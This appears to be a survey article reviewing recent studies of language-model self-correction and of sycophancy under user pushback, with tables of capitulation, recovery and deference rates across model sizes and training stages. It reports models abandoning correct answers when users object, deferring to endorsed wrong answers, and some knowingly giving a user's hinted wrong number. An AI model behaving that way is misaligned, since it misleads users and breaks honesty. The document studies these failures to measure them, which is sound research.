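Suppose filtering raises a small model's accuracy on a question from 40% to 46%, and a large model's from 80% to 84%. The absolute gap is 6 points for the small model and 4 for the large one, but the relative gap, which divides the gain by the initial error rate, is 10% for the small model and 20% for the large one.

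When models reasoned before scoring their answers from 1 to 10, the relative gap rose steadily, roughly with the logarithm of pretraining compute. The absolute gap showed no such trend. The smallest models solved some problems but gained nothing under nearly all the checking methods. Llama-2 7B was one of these models, while Llama-3 8B, almost the same size, did gain when it reasoned before judging. Pretraining compute depends on data as well as size, so the trend doesn't reflect parameter count alone.

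Lu and colleagues found almost no gain from self-checking in newer reasoning models, the Qwen3 and R1-Distill families, at any size. They describe this as an apparent contradiction of the earlier result. Part of the contradiction comes from comparing different measures, because the earlier study found that only the relative gap grew with compute, while verifier gain is an absolute measure. The earlier study also left out post-trained models, the kind that showed almost no gain.

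#### Do reasoning models already check themselves?

Lu and colleagues suggest that the gain is missing because reasoning models already check their work while solving a problem, which leaves few errors for a second check to find. Suppose a model's draft solutions to a set of problems contain 40 errors, and it catches 30 of them as it goes. Its checks missed the other 10, so repeating the same kind of check will probably miss most of them too.

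Phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong" appeared in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 and 73% from R1-Distill, compared with 1–2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Size can't explain this difference. The R1-Distill models started out as Qwen models, so their use of these phrases came from training on R1's solutions.

The count shows that these models use phrases associated with checking, but not that the checks catch errors. It also compares only four families, which differ in many other ways. Spontaneous checking can't explain why Qwen2.5's gain from self-checking also fell after post-training, because its models hardly ever check themselves spontaneously. Lu and colleagues report that post-training raised Qwen2.5's average accuracy by 8.2 points and Qwen3's by 35.4, leaving fewer errors to remove. That and the models' increased tendency to accept their own wrong solutions could reduce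 the gain even without spontaneous checking.

Qwen3 would allow a better test because users can turn its reasoning mode on or off. Researchers could measure the gain from asking the model to check its answer in each mode. If spontaneous checks remove that gain, the gain should return when reasoning is off.

### The same error in the model's own output

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models that know how to fix an error do so when the error is their own. He placed the same wrong solution either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished response, then let the model continue. If the model reaches the right answer in the first case but not in the second, it can't be for lack of knowledge. The blind spot is

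1 − (accuracy with the error in its own output) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A blind spot of 0 means the model does equally well in both cases, and a blind spot of 1 means it never recovers from the error in its own output.

Tsui tested 14 open non-reasoning models on 286 trivial questions (such as 1 + 1), 1,313 GSM8K problems with planted errors, and 448 harder problems with real mistakes made by a language model. The models' average blind spot, meaning their failure to correct errors in their own output that they could correct in a user's message, was 64.5%. Adding "Wait" after the wrong solution reduced it by 89.3%. On the GSM8K problems, average accuracy was 18% when the error was in the model's own output, 80% when "Wait" was added, and 88% when the error was in the user's message.

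Both small and large models have the blind spot, but results vary widely around the average. The next table gives accuracy on the 448 harder problems, with Qwen3's reasoning mode off.

| Model | Error in user's message | Error in own output | Blind spot | Own output, plus "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.1 | 2.0 | 89% | 19.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35.9 | 24.6 | 32% | 46.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.6 | 14.1 | 76% | 44.2 |
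| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.2 | 15.4 | 75% | 43.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.5 | 25.4 | 64% | 69.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.4 | 8.3 | 89% | 52.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 78.6 | 34.8 | 56% | 70.5 |

In every family, the larger models were better at fixing the user's error, but they weren't consistently better at fixing their own. Size helped the Llama models a great deal and made almost no difference to Qwen2.5, while the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did much better than the 32-billion-parameter one. On the GSM8K problems, Qwen3-14B again beat Qwen3-32B, by 9% to 5%, but Qwen2.5-72B beat Qwen2.5-7B by 58% to 19%.

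The blind spot is also a ratio, so a model that does badly in both cases can have a small one. Llama-3.3-70B has the smallest blind spot in the table, but it fixed fewer of the user's errors than Qwen2.5-7B. The accuracy columns are a better guide for choosing a model.

Turning on reasoning had a much larger and more consistent effect than size. Averaged over the three sets of problems, accuracy when the error was in the model's own output rose from 12% to 84% for Qwen3-14B, from 5% to 89% for Qwen3-32B and from 33% to 88% for Qwen3-235B. Each model has the same parameters in both modes, so size can't explain the change. This shows that reasoning models recover from errors as they work, which supports one part of Lu and colleagues' explanation, but it doesn't show that this recovery is why a later check finds so little.

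#### Two ways to trigger a correction

To see what keeps models from correcting themselves, Tsui compared the internal activity of two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, when an error came from the user and when it came from the model. He used the average difference as a direction in the network's internal state that tracks whose error it is. He then shifted the network along this direction while it processed an error in its own output, as though the error had come from the user. On the GSM8K problems, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 2% to 26%, while a shift of the same size in a random direction had no effect.

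"Wait" works better but barely moves the network along this direction, so it must trigger corrections in some other way, perhaps because re-examination often follows the word in ordinary text. Tsui didn't run this experiment on large models, so it is unknown whether either way of triggering corrections changes with model size.

#### Planted errors and natural ones

The 64.5% figure comes from planted errors, which models often have the knowledge to fix, so it doesn't show that models could fix two-thirds of the errors they make. Tsui also collected errors that three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters had made themselves and failed to correct. When he presented these as the user's work, the models fixed only 4.3–10.8% of them. The rest may have been beyond the models' ability, regardless of whose work they were said to be. A larger model might fix a greater share of its own errors because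 it knows more, or a smaller share because its errors are harder. Finding out which would require the same test on larger models.

### Naming an error and fixing it

A model can also fix an error without pointing it out. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) measured how often models explicitly name and reject a false statement. They inserted one, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's earlier reasoning and kept 30 problems per setting where the model continued without correcting it. They then asked the model to audit its reasoning. In some runs they also repeated the false statement, word for word, as a user message, a calculator output or a note from the system's memory.

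In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these outside sources significantly raised the share of responses that rejected the statement, by 23 to 93 percentage points. On arithmetic, Llama-3.3-70B never rejected the statement when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, but did so 87% of the time when it also appeared as a memory note. Repetition alone doesn't explain the effect, since repeating the statement inside Qwen2.5-72B's own reasoning raised the rejection rate only from 17% to 23%, compared with 70% for the memory note.

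Chen and colleagues conclude that models can check such statements but haven't learned to challenge their own reasoning. Their results on final answers fit this. Llama-3.3-70B reached the right answer 70% of the time even when it never named the error, because it silently worked the problem out again. With the memory note, its final accuracy was 57%, but that difference is only four problems and could easily be due to chance. Qwen2.5-72B's final accuracy was 77% without the note and 80% with it. Relabelling is useful where someone needs a record of the mistake, but in these tests it didn't reliably produce more correct answers.

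The source of a statement can affect a model's final answer. On problems it had previously solved, Qwen2.5-72B adopted a false statement about 83% of the time when the statement came from its own reasoning, but at most 3.3% when it came from outside.

These experiments can't rank models by size, because each model faced different problems, selected from its own failures. Reasoning models had less to gain from relabelling. GPT-OSS-20B already rejected 77% of the false statements in its own reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 rejected all of them, though with only 10 to 13 trials per condition. Qwen3-30B in reasoning mode rejected just 53% and improved by 30 points with the memory note, so training a model to reason doesn't guarantee that it will flag its mistakes.

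### The accuracy-correction paradox

Li reports an apparent disadvantage for stronger models. He gave 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems to DeepSeek-Chat, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, then asked each model to check and correct the answers it had got wrong. The weaker models corrected a larger share of their errors, which he calls the accuracy-correction paradox. The last two rows of the table are calculated from his counts.

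| | DeepSeek-Chat | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct first answers, out of 500 | 470 | 332 | 352 |
| Wrong answers repaired | 5 of 30 | 45 of 168 | 43 of 148 |
| Repair rate (95% interval) | 16.7% (6–35%) | 26.8% (20–34%) | 29.1% (22–37%) |
| Correct answers after repair | 475 | 377 | 395 |
| Break rate that would cancel the gain | 1.1% | 13.6% | 12.2% |

The paradox depends on just five repairs by DeepSeek. With three more, its rate would have been 26.7%, close to GPT-3.5's. The intervals overlap so much that DeepSeek could be either better or worse than GPT-3.5 at repairing its own errors.

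Even if the difference is real, the models were repairing different sets of problems. DeepSeek's 30 failures are probably among the hardest of the 500, while many of GPT-3.5's 168 failures are problems DeepSeek solved the first time. Suppose GPT-3.5 also failed the 30 problems DeepSeek failed, and repaired 3 of those and 42 of its other 138. Its overall repair rate would be the observed 26.8%, but it would have repaired only 10% of the 30 shared problems, compared with DeepSeek's 16.7%. A fair comparison would include only the problems both models got wrong.

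Li offers a similar explanation, that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors. Calculation mistakes made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of DeepSeek's, and the rest were mistakes in logic or in setting up the problem. The explanation is plausible, but the models classified their own errors, and a model that can't repair a mistake may not be able to classify it either.

The repair rate alone is also a poor guide to which model to use, because DeepSeek had more correct answers before any correction than either of the others had afterwards. This remains true when the weaker models get more help. With up to three rounds of review, GPT-3.5 repaired 114 of its errors, which would bring it to 446 correct answers, 24 fewer than DeepSeek got on its first attempt.

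These totals are optimistic because Li retested only wrong answers. In practice nobody knows which answers are wrong, so the models would review the correct ones too. DeepSeek would lose its whole gain if it changed 5 of its 470 correct answers to wrong ones, whereas GPT-3.5 could change 45 before losing its own. The stronger model is at a disadvantage here because it has more correct answers to lose, not because it is worse at repairing wrong ones.

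#### Detection and location

The same study shows that detecting errors and correcting them can be only loosely connected. GPT-3.5 judged 82% of its wrong solutions to be wrong and Claude 3 Haiku only 10%, yet the two models corrected similar shares. Haiku presumably fixed many errors by solving the problem again. GPT-3.5's higher rate may not mean that it is better at detecting errors, because it may also reject many of its correct solutions, which Li didn't measure.

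Giving the models hints about where they had gone wrong had mixed effects. The hints hurt every model, according to the paper, but DeepSeek's repair rate rose from 16.7% to 26.7%, while the rates for GPT-3.5 and Haiku fell to 15.5% and 12.8%. The models generated the hints themselves, so a wrong hint could have sent them to the wrong step. Earlier work by Tyen and colleagues, which Chen and colleagues cite, found that models could repair an error when given its true location but had trouble finding it. The two findings are compatible, and both suggest that locating errors was a major weakness of these older models.

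Even if the paradox were well established, it would provide little evidence about the effect of size, because the three models come from different developers and the sizes of the two weaker ones are undisclosed.

### Training models to check themselves

Models can learn to correct themselves by imitating examples. Tsui counted words such as "wait" and "however" in post-training data. In most ordinary collections of example answers, the typical answer contained none of these words, because people write and prefer polished solutions. In two large collections of solutions written by reasoning models, the typical counts were 30 and 170. Training on polished solutions therefore gives a model very few examples of an answer being revised partway through.

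To test whether this matters, he fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces that included corrections. Its accuracy with a planted error in its own output rose from 2% to 36% on GSM8K, and its blind spot shrank by 76% on average across the three sets. More than 98% of the traces weren't about mathematics, so the model probably learned a general habit of re-examining its work. But the smaller blind spot somewhat overstates the benefit, because the model's accuracy at fixing the user's errors on GSM8K fell from 65% to 56%.

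DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama models had much heavier training on R1's solutions, which are full of corrections. The table compares them with ordinary Llama models at each size, again with the error in the model's own output.

| Problems | Llama 8B | R1-Distill 8B | Llama 70B | R1-Distill 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 13.6 | 46.2 | 53.8 | 85.0 |
| GSM8K, planted errors | 1.9 | 59.9 | 27.5 | 91.6 |
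| Harder problems, real errors | 2.0 | 48.9 | 24.6 | 65.6 |

Both sizes improved by roughly the same number of points, so the larger model kept its lead. But training made more difference than size on two of the three sets, where the trained 8-billion-parameter model recovered from errors about twice as often as the ordinary 70-billion one. The gains come from better mathematics as well as a greater willingness to correct errors, because training on R1's solutions also teaches mathematics. The trained 8-billion-parameter model also fixed more of the user's errors on the harder problems, 49% compared with 18%.

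Reinforcement learning can produce the same habit without examples, because rewarding a right answer also strengthens any check that led to it. Chen and colleagues also cite methods that directly train a model to correct a wrong first attempt. They point out that this training rewards a correct final answer, so it doesn't necessarily teach a model to state what went wrong.

A model can also train on its own judgements by writing many answers and learning from those it rates highly. Song and colleagues found that within a few rounds, the answers a model rated highly were no better than its answers overall, and that larger models reached this point as fast as smaller ones. The answers also became less varied as training went on, which left fewer alternatives to choose from. The method hardly works for the smallest models, because their ratings don't separate good answers from bad ones.

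## Whether larger models hold correct answers under pushback

Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia, and it correctly answers Canberra. The user replies, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model then apologises and says the capital is Sydney, although the user offered no evidence and didn't name another city.

This is capitulation, because the model had already answered when the user objected. Deference is agreeing with an opinion stated in the question, as when a user asks "I think the capital of Australia is Sydney, but what is it?" and the model answers Sydney. Both are forms of sycophancy, but a model can be more prone to one than the other. A model that never gave way would also keep all its wrong answers, so a fair test of pushback has to count recoveries as well as capitulations.

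### The early claim about size

The first evidence that sycophancy grows with model size came from questions of opinion. In 2022, Perez and colleagues described a user's background and beliefs to a model, then asked it a question on which that user would have a view. Larger models agreed with the user more often. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) recounts the dispute that followed. Perez and colleagues had found that large pretrained models already agreed with users in this way, and that training on human feedback neither added to this tendency nor removed it. A 2023 study of Google's PaLM models also found that sycophancy grew with size before post-training, but that instruction tuning (post-training a model to follow instructions) increased it further.

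Also in 2023, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist repeated one of Perez and colleagues' tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy at any size. Only OpenAI's later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user. So sycophancy does not increase with size in all pretrained models.

Newer base models do agree with users. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) gave Perez and colleagues' questions to three base models from different families, with 3, 7 and 8 billion parameters. All three sided with the user 71–72% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. The scores didn't rise with size, but the range of sizes is too narrow for that to mean much. These tests also can't show whether a larger model keeps a correct answer, because questions of opinion don't have one.

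### Capitulation and recovery in eight models

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, tested whether eight instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models capitulate on facts, using a pool of 568 trivia questions. After each answer, the user expressed plain doubt, cited an authority, showed distress or appealed to what other people think. Each kind of pushback came in five wordings, and another language model judged the answers. The researchers separately counted capitulations and responses that withdrew an answer without giving another.

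Before collecting any data, the researchers publicly predicted that models of every size would capitulate at a higher rate than they recovered. The results contradicted this prediction.

| Model | Capitulation rate | Recovery rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 17.9% | 3.6% | 5.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 31.0% | 7.9% | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 23.7% | 13.3% | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.3% | 19.4% | 0.9 |
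| Qwen2.5-14B | 15.1% | 22.9% | 0.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.6% | 9.7% | 3.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.2% | 17.8% | 2.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.9% | 33.3% | 1.0 |

The ratio falls steadily with size in both families, but mostly because recovery rises. The largest Qwen model recovered more than six times as often as the smallest, while its capitulation rate was less than three percentage points lower. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave up correct answers almost as often as the 1-billion model, and the 3-billion model did so most often. The best evidence here that size helps a model hold a correct answer is that the capitulation rate fell from 31.0% in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to 15.1% in the 14-billion one.

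The capitulation rates may understate the benefit of size. They cover only questions that a model first answered correctly, and larger models answered more questions correctly. One comparison in the study used 61 questions for the smallest Qwen model and 339 for the largest. The smallest model was probably challenged on easy questions, while the largest was also challenged on harder ones. Comparing the models only on questions they all answered correctly would remove this difference.

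The three Llama models are also not independent tests of size, because Meta made the two smaller ones by cutting down the 8-billion-parameter model and training them on the outputs of larger models.

#### What a ratio of 1 means

As with a model's review of its own work, the effect of pushback on overall accuracy depends on how many answers were right at first. At the rates in the table, if Qwen2.5-14B got 80 of 100 questions right and then faced pushback on every answer, it would lose about 12 correct answers and repair about 5 wrong ones. If it had started with 50 right, it would lose about 8 and repair about 11. Losses and repairs balance when its initial accuracy is about 60%. For Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, they balance at just over 50%, so Aamir and Bin Adil's description of pushback as roughly neutral at 7 to 8 billion parameters holds only for a model that is right about half the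 time. Challenging every answer from a more accurate model would reduce the number of correct ones.

The recovery rates are less trustworthy than the capitulation rates. They come from 120 to 224 exchanges per model, compared with 274 to 1,480 for capitulation, and they seem to be based on unusual questions, where two checks of the model's answer disagreed. A text-matching program kept the questions that each model appeared to answer correctly, and the judge then marked those answers again. For Qwen2.5-7B, the program kept 381 questions, and the judge marked 345 of the answers correct. With four kinds of pushback, the other 36 questions would give 144 exchanges, which fits the reported range.

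If the recovery rates do come from those leftover questions, most recoveries began with a response that contained the right answer but that the judge marked wrong. One of the researchers checked 80 responses that the judge had marked incorrect and marked 14 of them correct. In some recoveries, then, the model may only have restated a correct answer more clearly. A better test would push back on ordinary wrong answers, with no filtering beforehand.

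#### An internal direction for capitulation

Aamir and Bin Adil also examined the models' internal states, using a method like the one Tsui used to study whose error a model was reading. For questions on which a model sometimes capitulated and sometimes held firm, they calculated the average difference between its internal states just before the two outcomes. This difference defines a direction, and they measured how well it separated capitulations from holds on questions left out of the calculation. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they had set 0.70 in advance as the minimum for a usable direction.

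No model with 3 billion parameters or fewer reached 0.70. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.78, Qwen2.5-14B 0.72 and Llama-3.1-8B 0.71. Removing the direction from Qwen2.5-7B while it ran lowered its capitulation rate from 17.8% to 13.0%. The same operation had no detectable effect on Llama-3.1-8B, or on Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose direction had failed the test. The researchers didn't try it on the 14-billion-parameter model.

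The causal evidence therefore comes from one model. The direction may also partly reflect the kind of pushback, because each exchange about a given question used a different kind. A second analysis held the kind of pushback constant and found broadly similar directions, so the kind of pushback is less likely to be the whole explanation.

### Size and instruction tuning

*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) is the broadest comparison of sizes. It measures deference in 56 open models from six families, with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. Many came in both base and instruction-tuned versions of the same size, so the researchers could examine size and tuning together.

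De Marez and colleagues gave models questions with two options, the correct answer and a plausible wrong one. They kept a question only if the model preferred the correct answer without pressure and had produced it at least once in 20 free-form attempts. They then added a line to the prompt that endorsed the wrong answer, such as a confident statement from the user, an expert's opinion or an offer of money.

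#### Margin and shift

A model can resist such a line because it strongly favoured the correct answer to begin with, or because the line has little influence on it. To separate these, De Marez and colleagues define the truth margin as

S = ln P(correct answer) − ln P(wrong answer)

An increase of 1 in the margin multiplies the odds in favour of the correct answer by about 2.7. If S₀ is the margin without pressure and ΔS is the change that pressure causes, the model switches to the wrong answer when

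S₀ + ΔS < 0

Suppose a small model gives the correct answer four times the probability of the wrong one, so its margin (the natural log of that ratio) is about 1.4. A larger model gives it 20 times the probability, for a margin of about 3.0. If a user's claim lowers both margins by 2, the small model ends at −0.6 and switches, while the larger one ends at 1.0 and keeps the correct answer. The claim influenced both models equally, but a test that only counts changed answers would make the larger one look less easily influenced.

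On average, the models switched answers 55% of the time when an expert endorsed the wrong answer and 17% of the time when a very unsure user did. They switched less than 1% of the time when a line added social context without endorsing an answer, such as a user claiming to be a professor, so they were responding to the endorsement itself.

#### How much size explains

De Marez and colleagues compared models by each one's switch rate under the pressure that affected it most. Their regression on size, tuning and model family explained about 59% of the variation between models (95% interval 39% to 78%). Size was the most important factor they measured. Including the way its effect depends on tuning, it accounted for about 63% of the explained variation, which is only a little over a third of the total.

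Size helped instruction-tuned models much more than base models. The next table compares the smallest and largest models within each family. A positive change in the second row means pressure moved the larger model's margin less. The changes are medians, so the first two rows don't add up exactly to the third.

| Change from smallest to largest | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
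| Margin without pressure | +2.88 | +7.68 |
| Resistance to the shift | −0.85 | +1.44 |
| Margin under pressure | +2.19 | +9.55 |
| Cases where the larger model had the higher margin under pressure | 81.0% | 94.1% |

Larger instruction-tuned models switched answers less often than smaller ones, both on questions they had answered with a narrow margin and on those they had answered with a wide one. Among base models, the switch rate showed no clear trend with size. Larger base models usually kept a higher margin under pressure, but many of those gains didn't change which answer came out ahead.

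#### When tuning makes a model less robust

Instruction tuning lowered the average switch rate on identical questions from 23.3% to 16.3%. The tuned model had the lower worst-case rate in 17 of 23 pairs. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and the sixth was Qwen3-14B.

In the pairs below 7 billion parameters, tuning raised the worst-case switch rate by a median of 42 points where it hurt, and lowered it by only 9 points where it helped. As size increased, tuning changed from harmful to helpful just once in Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, but in the other four families it switched between harmful and helpful more than once. A small tuned model is therefore not necessarily less sycophantic than its base version.

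Nearly all the benefit of tuning came from a larger margin without pressure. Tuned models have more widely spread margins, and after adjusting for this, De Marez and colleagues found no reliable difference in how far pressure moved the tuned and untuned versions. A large margin protects a model's right answers, but Yao and colleagues point out that it also protects wrong answers from correction. De Marez and colleagues warn that training a model to be less overconfident could make it easier to sway.

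#### Larger models and different sources

Yao and colleagues extended the comparison to Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 to 72 billion, using multiple-choice exam questions and the same kind of margin. Size added little to a base model's margin, which stayed between 2 and 5 at every size. When the prompt had no chat formatting, the typical margin was 3.5 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama base model and 5.0 for the 8-billion tuned one. A plain statement of the user's opinion moved the Llama models' margins by 2 to 4 at both sizes. By contrast, De Marez and colleagues found that pressure usually moved the larger tuned models a little less.

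Larger models did distinguish better between sources. As size increased, they gave more weight to a professor's opinion relative to the user's. In chat format, the tuned Qwen model with 7 billion parameters lowered the effect of a claim by only 0.2 when its source was described as almost always wrong. The versions with 14 to 72 billion parameters lowered it by about 4. Llama-3.1-70B lowered it by only 0.7, so the benefit depends on model family as well as size.

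The claim in these experiments was part of the original question, so they don't show whether very large models give in less to pushback. Yao and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark that tested this, SYCON Bench, in which 17 models were put under pressure over several turns. Greater size and reasoning training both strengthened resistance.

#### Differences at the same size

Models of nearly equal size can respond very differently to pushback. When Yao and colleagues told released models with 7 or 8 billion parameters "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the models gave up between 6% and 52% of the answers they had held most firmly, depending on the model. In Aamir and Bin Adil's study, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model gave in nearly twice as often as the Qwen model of the same size. These gaps are as large as many of those between smaller and larger models in the same family.

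A single sycophancy score also hides differences in how models respond to a user's tone. In *SyPS*, Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) gave nine open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters the same personal situations and opinions, but varied cues such as distress or a request for reassurance. Some models took the user's side whatever the cue. Others took it less often when the prompt was neutral, but changed their judgement more when the cue changed. The ranking of two models can therefore depend on whether a test measures average agreement or stability. The prompts had no factual answers, so the study can't show which models would keep a correct answer under pushback.

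### Whether sycophancy comes from pretraining or post-training

Comparing model sizes is difficult partly because training strongly affects sycophancy. Three 2026 studies tested open models at successive stages of training. The stages after pretraining usually include fine-tuning and then preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse responses. Their findings differ on which stage produces sycophancy.

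Yao and colleagues propose that deference and capitulation have separate origins. They tested 13 checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from five lines of development. Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt and ranked most sources in the same order as its post-trained versions. But under a bare objection, the base models they could measure largely kept their answers, while every post-trained version capitulated more often than its base. On this account, earlier researchers disagreed because some had measured deference and others capitulation.

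The other two studies measured both kinds of behaviour, so they can test this explanation. Yang and colleagues followed three models through training. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) followed 30 lines of development through 741 checkpoints.

| Study | Deference before post-training | Capitulation before post-training | Effect of post-training on capitulation |
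|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | In every base model | Mostly absent under a bare objection | Increased it |
| Yang and colleagues | 71–72% agreement with opinions | 59–78% | Reduced it in all three models |
| Huang and Cai | In most lines | In most lines | Increased or reduced it |

Distinguishing deference from capitulation resolves only part of the disagreement. All three studies found deference before post-training, but they conflict on capitulation, where Yang and colleagues' results are almost the opposite of Yao and colleagues'.

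#### The same base model in two tests

The choice of models can't fully explain the conflict, because both teams tested Llama-3.1-8B and Tülu 3, which other researchers post-trained from the Llama model. Under Yao and colleagues' bare objection, the Llama base model mostly kept its answers and Tülu 3 abandoned more of them. In Yang and colleagues' test, the base model gave in more often, 59.0% of the time compared with 45.7% for the final version of Tülu 3.

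Yang and colleagues used four increasingly forceful rebuttals, which included justifications and citations. Yao and colleagues' user only expressed doubt, without giving a reason or another answer. When that user instead named a wrong answer, the Llama base model switched to it about half the time.

This suggests that base models respond mainly to the content of an objection, much as they respond to a claim in the original question, while post-training also teaches models to give way simply because someone objects. That would explain how the same base model could resist bare doubt but yield to a detailed rebuttal. Neither team tested this directly. They also scored answers differently, since Yang and colleagues had a language model judge written answers and Yao and colleagues read the probabilities of the answer letters. Running both kinds of pushback on the same questions, with the same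 scoring, would show whether the explanation is right.

#### Instruction data before post-training

Huang and Cai's results don't fit this explanation as easily, because they found that models also gave in to bare challenges before post-training. They asked whether actions in short moral stories were wrong or acceptable, and they wrote the model's first verdict themselves. A model may abandon a verdict it didn't choose more readily than one of its own. Random instability can't explain the result, because they subtracted the rate at which models changed their verdicts after a neutral remark.

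The timing of capitulation varied with the training data. In OLMo-3 7B, an opposing opinion initially raised the chance of abandoning a verdict by 24 percentage points more than a neutral remark did. Within 2,000 training steps after developers added instruction-like data, still before post-training, that difference reached 59 points. In K2-Horizon 3.7B, capitulation was already present at the first checkpoint tested. In Apertus 8B, it stayed low until fine-tuning. The division between pretraining and post-training therefore explains less about the timing than it seems to, because developers sometimes put similar material in both.

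None of the three studies supports blaming capitulation on preference training alone. Yang and colleagues found that preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points in those four. Yao and colleagues found that the training reduced capitulation in Tülu 3 but increased it in OLMo-2.

Models of the same size with the same base can also give in to pushback on different questions. Huang and Cai tried to predict which verdicts the final version of Tülu-3 8B would abandon. After they accounted for its behaviour without pressure, results from its own preference-training checkpoint removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, while results from another model built on the same base removed only 19%. Testing one model is therefore a poor way to predict which questions another will give in on, even when their size and pretraining are identical.

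### Wrong hints on hard arithmetic

Chang (2026), in *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control*, claims instead that stronger models follow a user's wrong answer more often than weaker ones on hard problems. Chang took the 100 GSM8K problems that needed the longest reasoning and added a line to each in which the user claimed to have calculated the answer and gave a wrong number. Frontier models repeated that number 8.0% of the time, while GPT-3.5 never did. On a set of 500 easier problems, GPT-3.5 repeated the wrong number 24% of the time, and the stronger models did better.

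The 8.0% failure rate represents eight failures on 100 problems. If two models were equally likely to follow the hint, a split of eight to none would occur less than 1% of the time, so the difference is probably real for this set. But eight failures are too few to estimate the effect precisely, and GPT-3.5's size is undisclosed, so a comparison with it can't establish a trend with model size.

GPT-3.5 never followed the wrong hint on the hard problems, but this doesn't show that it resisted the user. Chang argues that following a wrong hint on a hard problem requires a model to build a plausible argument for the wrong number, and that GPT-3.5 couldn't do this. GPT-3.5 followed wrong hints more often on easier problems, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because a model could also copy the number without any argument. Chang reports that stronger models sometimes worked out the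 right answer, recognised that the hint was wrong, and gave the hinted number anyway.

The measure also counts every answer that matches the hint, including answers to problems the model couldn't have solved without it, so it doesn't measure how often the hint replaces a correct answer the model would otherwise have given. On the hard problems, GPT-3.5 was right 43% of the time and the frontier models 76%. A user who gave a wrong hint would still have received many more correct answers from the frontier models.

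## How pushback changes comparisons between models

A more accurate model doesn't always keep its lead when users object, because it can give up many correct answers. Let A be the share of first answers that are correct, c the capitulation rate among those correct answers, and r the recovery rate among the wrong ones. If a user challenges every answer, then

accuracy after pushback = A × (1 − c) + (1 − A) × r

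This is the formula for a model's review of its own work, with the user's objection in place of the review.

### How a ranking reverses

Suppose Model X is more accurate than Model Y but gives in more easily.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| First answers correct (A) | 90% | 80% |
| Capitulation rate (c) | 30% | 10% |
| Recovery rate (r) | 10% | 20% |
| Correct after pushback | 64% | 76% |

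After pushback on 100 questions, Model X changes 27 correct answers to wrong ones and corrects 1 wrong answer. Model Y changes 8 correct answers to wrong ones and corrects 4 wrong answers, so it goes from 10 points behind Model X to 12 points ahead.

First-answer accuracy measures how well a model reasons unaided, so it is the right figure for a program that takes the first answer it gets. Accuracy after pushback matters more for a user who questions every answer, or for a program that automatically asks "Are you sure?" The capitulation rate is how often a model abandons a correct answer after an objection, and the recovery rate is how often it corrects a wrong one. Model X had solved the 27 problems on which it later gave up its correct answer, so its fall to 64% doesn't show that it can't solve them.

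Most users challenge only some answers, so which model is better depends partly on the user. If a user challenges a random share q of the answers, Model X ends with 90 − 26q correct answers out of 100 and Model Y with 80 − 4q, so Model X stays ahead until the user challenges about 45% of answers. A user who knows the subject well enough to challenge only wrong answers would get 91 correct answers from Model X and 84 from Model Y.

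An answer-change rate can't replace these figures, because it counts changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right alike. Two models could each start at 80% accuracy and change 20 of 100 answers after pushback, yet one could end at 60% and the other at 100%.

### SycoLens

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, studied how much these comparisons depend on the test. They built a procedure called SycoLens and ran it on 11 commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with about 760,000 replays in total. Each replay contains a question, an answer (usually one the model gave earlier), one line of pushback, and a request to answer again. A matched control is identical except that it omits the pushback. They measure the effect of the pushback as how often models change their answers with it minus how often they do without it.

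The control matters because models also change their answers when nobody objects. On the longest arithmetic problems in the study, Claude Haiku 4.5 did so up to 26% of the time. Without a control, those changes would have looked like effects of the user's pushback.

#### Opinions and challenges

One question set has 240 short first-person stories, and the model must say whether the narrator's action was wrong or acceptable. Huang and Zhang don't treat either verdict as correct, so these results show how often models change their answers but not whether they capitulate. In some replays the user states an opinion ("I'm fairly confident this was wrong"), and in others the user challenges the answer without stating a view ("I don't think your answer is right"). The table shows how much more often models changed their answers than in the control, in percentage points.

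| Model | Opposing opinion | Bare challenge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | About 0 | About 0 |

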